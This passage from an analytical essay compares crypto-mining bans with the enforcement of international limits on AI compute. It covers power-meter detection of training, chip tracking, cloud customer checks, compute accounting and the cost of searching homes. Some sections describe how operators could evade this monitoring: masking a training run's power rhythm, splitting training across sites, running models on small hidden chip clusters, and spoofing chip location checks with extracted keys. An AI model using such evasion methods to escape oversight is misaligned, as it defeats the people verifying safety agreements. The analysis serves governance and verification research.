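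Scher and colleagues seem too pessimistic about electricity monitoring by domestic power companies. They rate it as somewhat useful to a country's own authorities at 10,000 H100-equivalents and give it no role at 1,000 or below. The mining cases suggest it can help at far smaller sites, at least as one source of leads. For the smallest groups of chips, Scher and colleagues would rely mainly on compulsory reporting, payments to owners who hand over their chips, sting operations and black-market monitoring. They rate sales records and inspections as only somewhat useful at that size.

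Their timetable calls for the authorities to register all sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100 and the rest within two years. The early steps look feasible, since China's main mining provinces took only about a month to order their large mines to close. Two years looks optimistic for the smallest sites, because Iran was still looking for mines of that size five years after its first ban. However, far fewer people can spend $500,000 on chips than can buy a few old rigs, so an AI authority would have fewer owners to find.

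Even perfect enforcement of the 16-chip limit would not stop every dangerous use. Scher and colleagues chose the limit mainly with training in mind. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to complete a training run of 10^22 operations, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach 10^24, which is prohibited. But the expert quoted in the first section thought that eight to sixteen GPUs might be enough to run a frontier model. If those are H100s, the owner could keep them at home without telling anyone. Scher and colleagues accept that the limit might have to be lowered, for instance to eight chips, which would mean searching for sites that draw less than 10 kW.

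### What a meter can say about the work

An authority that has located the chips still has to find out what they are doing. Hourly smart meter readings are too coarse to show this, but a meter that takes readings more often could reveal training. In a large training run, many chips calculate at high power and then draw less while they exchange results, repeating this cycle about once a second. Chips that serve users don't follow this cycle, because requests of different lengths start and finish at different times.

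Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested a way to find this rhythm in a whole facility's power use. They simulated data centres whose operators claimed to be running mainly inference. When the operator did not try to hide a large training run, the method detected it at least 96% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

Operators who knew about the meter could hide training from it more often. The most effective attempt went unnoticed in up to 73% of five-minute periods. But frontier training takes days to months, and after one day the detection method had caught at least 87% of the runs. In small experiments, hiding also required 93 to 267% more computing to train an equally good model. At that rate, a one-month run would take about two to four months on the same chips. Many companies would give up, but a government that badly wanted the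 model might not.

For the day-long test, Kimpson and colleagues aimed for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and the test wrongly flagged three of 2,000 simulated honest facilities. At that rate, an authority that monitored 1,000 honest sites might wrongly suspect one or two. The real figure could be higher, because the meter detects a regular cycle and work other than training can have one too. A company that runs a model on a huge batch of test questions overnight may look as if it is training a model.

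All of these results come from simulations. Kimpson and colleagues based the training part on published measurements, but they had to build their own model of inference and haven't checked it against a real facility. Their method also needs a meter that the operator can't tamper with and that takes at least two readings a second, 7,200 times as many as an hourly smart meter. An authority could install one only at a site it already knows about, such as a registered data centre.

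The method can't distinguish permitted inference from forbidden inference. If a model writes a 1,000-word children's story for one person and 1,000 words of cyberattack instructions for another, the chips do almost the same amount of work in almost the same pattern, and the meter shows no useful difference. An inspector would have to see the requests or the answers to tell them apart.

Scher and colleagues agree that checking that nobody is creating a new AI is much easier than checking that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work. In August 2025 they thought this difference mattered less because the models of the time did not obviously seem able to speed up work on creating superintelligence much. They warned that monitoring would become harder, or even impossible, if models kept improving before an agreement took effect.

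### What the network would reveal

Internet providers could find very small mines because a miner has to stay connected to a pool, or at least to the coin's network. An AI model can run with no outside connection once its files are on a server. For AI, there is also no list of pool addresses to look for and no common protocol like Stratum, so Shi and colleagues' method of contacting a suspected pool has no equivalent.

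Even an AI server that is online can send very little data. Models write text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. A server producing 1,000 tokens a second, at about four characters each, would send 4 kilobytes a second. That is about half as much data as an uncompressed phone call, so an internet provider could not identify the server by traffic volume.

For sites that inspectors already know about, Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips so that text can get through but the much larger amounts of data needed for training cannot. This would let an operator keep serving users while making it hard to join the groups together for a large training run.

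Training inside one building is also hard to see from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that the chips exchange their results over the site's internal network, so an internet provider sees only occasional traffic such as downloads of data and software. An operator can disguise that traffic or do without it.

Training across several buildings should be easier to notice. Scher and Thiergart worry that a government could divide 100,000 chips among 20 sites, and they think it could easily afford to do so if this made training 30% more expensive. But the sites would have to send each other results that normally stay inside one building. If a model has 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and each takes up two bytes, a full copy is 200 gigabytes. A site that sent one copy every hour would upload an average of about 440 megabits a second.

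That much network traffic would be highly unusual for a house but normal for a data centre, and better training methods could reduce it. A government could also send the data over its own cables. Network monitoring would therefore work best against a private group trying to train a model across many homes, which would also be the hardest group to find through its electricity use.

Selling access to a hidden model requires an internet connection and customers, any of whom could report the service. A private user needs neither, so the best leads outside the building may be the electricity bill, the heat from the cooling units and the people who know what is inside.

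## Choosing whether to control electricity, chips or use

A government that wants to limit AI computing can control the electricity that runs the chips, the supply of chips, or what people do with them. The governments that banned mining relied mostly on controlling electricity, which made sense because several of them wanted to save it and most miners care a great deal about its price.

### What a kilowatt-hour earns

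Belov (2026) reported in *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20* that on 6 December 2026 Bitcoin miners were earning a record low of $19.04 a day for each petahash per second (1,000 TH/s). At that rate, Bitmain's S21 XP, which makes 270 TH/s and draws 3.6 kW, earns 5.9 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the older S19K Pro earns only 3.5 cents. An owner who pays more per kilowatt-hour than a machine earns loses money by running it.

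AI chips earn far more. An index of actual rentals put the price of an H100 at $2.74 an hour in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price was $3.53.

| Machine | Revenue per day | Electricity per day | Revenue per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| S19K Pro | $2.28 | 66 kWh | 3.5 cents |
| S21 XP | $5.14 | 87 kWh | 5.9 cents |
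| H100, rented all day | $65.76 | 24–29 kWh | $2.28–2.74 |

The H100 earns 39 to 47 times as much per kilowatt-hour as the better mining machine. The H100 figure is based on rent, which is a cautious substitute for inference revenue because a company that rents chips to sell inference has to charge its customers more than the rent or lose money. The H100 would still earn about 20 times as much if it sat idle half the time.

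Mining revenue changes quickly. CoinLab's *Bitcoin hashprice explained* (2026) calculated $25.70 a day per petahash per second on 30 November, six days before Belov's figure, and cites $49 for June 2024. Even at $49, an S21 XP would earn only 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Newer AI chips widen the gap. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an implied rental price of $9.52 an hour for Nvidia's B200, which is not a record of actual rentals. If a B200 draws 2 kW with its share of the server and cooling, it would earn $4.76 per kilowatt-hour at that price.

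Sichuan's surcharge of 2 yuan (about 31 cents) per kilowatt-hour would make mining unprofitable at today's prices, but it would cost the owner of an H100 about 37 cents an hour, or 13% of the income from renting out the chip. To use up all that income, electricity would have to cost at least $2.28 per kilowatt-hour, about 50 times the median price in the Cambridge survey.

Electricity prices would have to rise further to stop people from running chips they already own than to stop them from buying new ones. An H100 that costs about $31,000 and lasts four years works out to 89 cents per hour, so buying one becomes unprofitable when electricity reaches about $1.54 per kilowatt-hour. An owner has already spent that money and will keep running the chip until the price reaches $2.28. No government could charge households or factories either price, so it would need a special tariff for AI and a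 way to identify the customers who should pay it.

A tariff would also have little effect on an AI company's customers. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* estimates that running open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, costs $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens on rented hardware in constant use. Electricity at the Cambridge price is about 2% of an H100's rent. If electricity is a similar share of Ornn's figures, it adds less than a cent to the cost of a million output tokens.

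Some mining companies have noticed the difference in revenue. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin (BTC) Hash Ribbon Recovery Nears 1.1 Zettahashes Per Second* (2026) describes miners shifting resources to AI data centres.

All these figures assume that the operator wants to make money. Nearly every miner does, but an AI operator might instead want a military advantage, a scientific result or a weapon, and would then treat electricity as a cost of the project. At $2.28 per kilowatt-hour, 16 H100s would use about $380,000 of electricity a year, which is less than the chips cost and which a government or a rich group could afford.

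Electricity records are still useful for finding sites, since the power company already collects them. They should reveal most large sites on the grid but, as the mining cases showed, only an unknown share of small ones.

### Why China's factories kept making rigs

China banned mining but not the manufacture of mining machines. Stopping production could have badly damaged the industry worldwide, since Bitmain alone made 70% of the world's Bitcoin mining machines in 2018, according to George and colleagues. Instead, exports of the machines rose after the ban.

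Using American customs records, George and colleagues found that imports of mining machines, both from China and from other countries, grew by 58% relative to imports of similar electronics. The increase peaked several months after the ban. The researchers conclude that American miners wanted more machines, and that Chinese miners selling off equipment from closed mines can't explain the whole rise.

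The export of mining rigs was not a failure by China's own standards, because a rig running in Texas uses no Chinese electricity. An authority that considered the computing itself dangerous would have to treat those exports very differently.

It would also have better options, because very few companies can make AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the supply chain:

- The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.
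- TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory.
- SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are the only makers of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

Inspectors at these companies could record each chip as it leaves the factory and follow it through testing and packaging to a registered data centre. Governments would refuse transfers to anyone outside the system and halt production at any factory they couldn't inspect. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work today, and that in the worst case governments could stop all production. They think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible for now. If simpler chips were ever enough, a secret factory might become possible, but it would still be bigger and easier to find than the sites that used its chips.

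Chip tracking could fail during transport. A thief who needs 10,000 chips has to divert many shipments, but two eight-chip servers are enough for one who needs 16. Smugglers brought mining rigs into Iran by boat, and AI chips are worth far more per kilogram than mining rigs.

Chips could also help to show where they are. In the method Scher and Thiergart describe, a chip answers messages from servers around the world, and the delay in each answer sets a maximum distance between the chip and that server. A signal travels about 200 km through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 km away by cable, since the signal has to travel both ways. That could show that a chip has left its country, but not which building it is in. Each chip signs its answers with a secret key, and anyone who extracts the key can make another computer answer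 in its place, so the method needs chips that are harder to tamper with than today's.

### What the count of 20.2 million chips leaves out

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of them, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners.

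"Traced" here means that Epoch AI estimated who owns the chips. It divides total sales among the likely buyers, using chipmakers' earnings, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. Nobody has a list of serial numbers. The count covers who owns the chips, not where they are or who is renting them. It excludes chips still in the makers' warehouses and treats chips smuggled into China separately.

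Five American companies own more than 70% of the world's AI computing power, and Google alone has about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. It is encouraging that none of the five could easily hide its data centres. Most of the "other" owners are probably ordinary too. Epoch AI lists smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, businesses that want their own hardware and national laboratories.

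Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the remaining chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If each were equal to an H100, they would draw 1 to 1.2 GW, about the low estimate of the power used by mining that stayed hidden in China in September 2021. In groups of 16, they would fill 62,500 sites.

Tracking new chips does nothing to locate these. It does stop their number from growing, which is something no mining ban achieved. Iran's miners could replace each rig they lost, so raids had to keep up with purchases. Suppose instead that nobody can buy replacements and that the authorities seize a fixed share s of the remaining hidden chips each year. The share left after t years is

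(1 − s)^t

If the authorities seize 11% of the chips a year, the highest rate that Iran's figures could support, 31% are left after ten years. At the more likely rate of 1% a year, 90% are left. Controlling the supply of chips therefore lets slow enforcement add up over time, but it can't compensate for almost no enforcement.

Waiting for the hidden chips to become obsolete might not work either. Old mining rigs become worthless because they compete with newer ones for a nearly fixed reward. The S19K Pro, for example, loses about a dollar a day when electricity costs 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. An old AI chip keeps doing the same amount of computing, and better software lets it accomplish more with that computing. Ornn argues that demand for open-weight models is keeping older Nvidia chips useful for longer than companies usually assume in their accounts.

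The tracking proposals also exclude consumer GPUs. Koopmanschap and Barten leave them for later research, but warn that they will increasingly be able to handle a given amount of computing. If a gaming card did a fifth of an H100's work, 80 cards would reach the 16-chip limit proposed by Scher and colleagues. The cards would be slower at training because they exchange data slowly, but they could easily run separate copies of a small model. People buy these cards to play games, so a register of owners would be enormous and almost useless as a list of suspects.

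### Licences and the size at which they begin

Rules on use are meant to leave harmless computing alone. A licensing authority decides who may compute on a large scale, and must then detect both people who never applied and licence holders who lie about what they compute.

Proposals differ greatly in how much computing power would require a licence. Scher and colleagues would monitor any group of more than 16 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten report that regulation would start at 10^17 operations per second under *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and at 10^18 under Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second, so those thresholds equal about 100 and 1,000 chips.

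A licensing requirement that starts at 1,000 chips is much easier to enforce than one that starts at 16, because regulators only have to search for sites of about 1 MW or more. But it lets someone run a frontier-sized model on 72 chips without a licence.

Iran's seasonal bans made a mining licence hardly worth having. An AI licence could be more attractive, because it could give a company access to new chips that unlicensed companies would have trouble buying. Iran could not offer miners a similar reward, because smuggled rigs were easy to get.

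### What a cloud provider could notice

Most AI developers rent their computing. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own only a small part of the computing they use and get most of it from companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google. A law that made those providers check their customers would reach a large share of AI work without anyone searching a building.

The provider would have to find out who the customer really is, whether several accounts belong to the same person, and what the chips are doing. Spending is an obvious clue. A training run of 10^24 operations, which Scher and colleagues would prohibit, takes about 690,000 H100-hours at 40% efficiency. At $2.74 an hour, that costs $1.9 million, and relatively few customers spend that much. A run of 10^22 operations, where their monitoring would begin, costs only $19,000, which many small companies spend on ordinary computing.

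Running a model is harder to notice. Eight H100s cost about $16,000 a month, and a hospital analysing scans or a studio rendering films could have the same bill. Shanghai's data centres had to look for mining on their customers' machines, but mining is recognisable by its software and its connections to mining pools. A provider might have to read a customer's requests to identify a forbidden use of an AI model.

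Customers can also rent computing power from another country. An AI developer can log in to a foreign data centre the same day, without shipping hardware abroad as China's miners had to. George and colleagues therefore expect AI computing to move easily. Duties on cloud providers would need to apply wherever there are many chips.

### Controls built into the chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes three ways inspectors could use the hardware to check the operator's account. Security features inside a chip could record traces of its work for a confidential check. A device on the cables between chips could check the data they exchange against what the operator declared. Sensors could measure power use to show whether the declared work accounts for all of it.

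All three depend on what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, in which the operator has to show that the chips spent so much time on permitted work that too little was left for a violation. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.3 million chip-hours in a month. The table shows how much of that time each violation would need.

| Violation | Chip-hours needed | Share of the month |
|---|---|---|
| Training run of 10^24 operations | 690,000 | 9.5% |
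| Training run of 10^22 operations | 6,900 | 0.1% |
| Running a forbidden model on 16 chips all month | 11,700 | 0.16% |

Inspectors have to account for a little over 90% of the time to rule out the large run, which sounds achievable. They need to account for more than 99.8% to rule out the forbidden model, and ordinary measurement errors could easily exceed the remaining 0.2%.

Scher and Thiergart hope to avoid this problem by keeping the model's files in a secure, closely monitored data centre. This must start before anyone copies the files. They also suggest training models to refuse to help break an agreement. They think this is probably feasible for 2024 models with a few years of work, but possibly very hard for more advanced ones.

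Most of the technology isn't ready. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version of a secure processor in less than two years. This processor would sit beside existing chips and could destroy them if someone tampered with it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists many unsolved problems and warns that insecure chips may need replacing. It covers only operations that use thousands of chips for months, so its methods do not extend to a server in a spare room. A hidden chip has a monitoring device only if someone installed it before the chip disappeared.

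### The cost of searching homes and firms

A rule that covers smaller sites requires inspectors to enter more private places. Even a very good electricity test can produce dozens of false alarms for every real site. Without a mining pool's traffic to narrow the list, inspectors looking for AI might have to visit thousands of homes and businesses where nobody had broken the rule.

Each visit would also be more intrusive than a search for Bitcoin rigs, because the inspector would have to check what the GPUs are running. That could mean looking through a family's files, a law firm's documents or a company's unreleased product.

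Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement could expose sensitive information and create some opportunities for authoritarian government. They judge these risks smaller than those of continuing to build more powerful AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends limiting checks to large-scale computing, using technology that keeps data confidential, and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

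Checking only sites with thousands of AI chips protects households well, because hardly anyone has that many at home, but it leaves small sites unsearched. A country could instead require a warrant for each search and accept that inspectors will miss operators who leave little evidence. Paying people to surrender their chips is even less intrusive, but it will not persuade someone who wants the chips for a forbidden purpose.

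### Whether the mining record is encouraging

The mining bans give good reason for optimism about limits on AI. China probably stopped more than half of its Bitcoin mining within four months, without making mining a crime. AI computing is even more concentrated in large sites with well-known owners, so a similar effort should remove a larger share of it.

Controlling the supply of chips could then deal with much of the rest. Unlike hidden miners, who could always buy more rigs, hidden AI operators would have to manage with the chips they had. Scher and colleagues believe their combination of chip tracking, monitoring and limits on research would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it today, although they say the political will does not yet exist.

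The first argument against this is that probably at least a fifth of the original mining survived. A fifth of the world's leading AI chips would be about 4 million. If they could all be connected, they would provide more computing power than the largest training run Epoch AI expected within two years.

Nobody could hide 4 million chips in small groups and easily connect them. A more realistic estimate takes one-fifth of only the 4.5 million chips without a traced owner, which gives 900,000. Even that seems high, since most of those chips probably belong to legitimate businesses. But 16 chips may be plenty for someone who wants to run a finished model.

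Mining also moved abroad, which offset about a third of the electricity China saved. For AI, Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They also estimate that if the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the agreement elsewhere, another country might catch up in a couple of years. They therefore consider global enforcement essential. Mining had no such agreement, so we can't tell from its record whether one would work.

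The redeployment of GPUs after Ethereum's switch points to another weakness. Closing an AI site leaves the owner with chips that have many lawful uses and can later be put back to forbidden work. An authority can prevent this by moving the chips to monitored centres, as Scher and colleagues propose, or by destroying them. Destroying AI chips would achieve more than Malaysia's crushing of mining machines did, if the owners couldn't buy replacements.

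These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different rules. The record supports confidence in a limit on frontier training, which still needs thousands of chips working together, but gives much less support to a ban on running a model whose files have already spread. Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion by examining the technology. As violations come to require less computing, they expect the search for hidden sites to fail first, while chip tracking and the monitoring of known sites hold up fairly well.

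### If dangerous AI needs very little hardware

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's learning algorithms, thinks the search could become hopeless. He expects the most powerful future AI to work more like a brain than today's language models do, and thinks it may need no more hardware than a gaming computer. The main evidence that this is possible is the brain itself, which runs on about 20 watts. A child also learns to speak from far fewer words than a language model is trained on.

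In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith estimated that 10^15 operations per second are probably enough to match what a brain does, with a likely range from 10^13 to 10^17. One H100 chip performs about 10^15, so the range runs from a hundredth of an H100 to a hundred of them. At 10^15 operations per second, thirty years of learning would take about 10^24 operations, which is the limit at which Scher and colleagues would prohibit training. A somewhat more efficient algorithm would stay below that limit, and the finished system could run on one chip.

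No government enforcing a mining ban has shown that it can reliably find equipment of that size. A gaming computer draws less power than a single S9, and it doesn't have to contact a mining pool.

One reply is that nobody has built such an algorithm and today's AI needs large amounts of hardware to train, so a limit on large training runs could still prevent the most immediate dangers. This is a fair reason to impose the limit, but it doesn't address Byrnes's worry about what happens later, because millions of suitable chips would already be in people's homes when somebody discovered the algorithm.

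Critics can also question the comparison with a single human life, because a newborn's brain already has a structure that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. Developers might need a huge number of experiments to find something equivalent. Those experiments could take far more computing than the final training run, in which case a limit on hardware would slow them down. Supporters of Byrnes's view can answer that researchers may avoid most of those experiments by learning the structure from neuroscience or working it out from theory. Neither side can settle this without a much better understanding of the brain.

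Scher and colleagues propose limits on research, which address this problem more directly. The limits would forbid work that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, and inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers. But such limits would be very difficult to enforce, because two people discussing an algorithm leave almost nothing for an inspector to find, unlike a hidden mine, which gives off heat.

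### How much hidden capacity is tolerable

A mining ban helps a grid operator in proportion to the load it removes. If miners use 1,000 MW and the ban removes 800 MW, the operator has 800 MW more for other customers, whether the remaining 200 MW is used in one mine or 10,000 homes. Finding the last few miners may cost more than their electricity is worth.

For an authority that wants to prevent a single catastrophe, the benefit depends on how many sites there were to begin with. Suppose each hidden AI site has a 1% chance of causing the catastrophe, independently of the others. With n sites, the chance that at least one of them does so is

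1 − 0.99^n

The table shows how much this chance falls if the authority finds and closes 80% of the sites in time.

| Hidden sites at the start | Chance of catastrophe with no search | After closing 80% of sites |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 2% |
| 50 | 39% | 10% |
| 500 | 99% | 63% |
| 5,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

If each site has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, closing eight of ten sites removes about 80% of the danger, so a ban as incomplete as China's would be very worthwhile. The same ban would achieve almost nothing if there were 5,000 sites. The 1% is only an assumption, and more hidden sites would be tolerable if the risk per site were lower. At 0.01%, closing 80% of 5,000 sites would cut the chance of catastrophe from 39% to about 10%.

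Better electricity monitoring raises the share of hidden sites an authority finds, but limiting the supply of chips reduces the number it has to look for. An authority that starts tracking chips early may face only a few dozen hidden sites, and imperfect methods can then do a lot of good. If it waits until tens of thousands of people own enough hardware, it will need a nearly perfect search, which no mining ban has come close to achieving.
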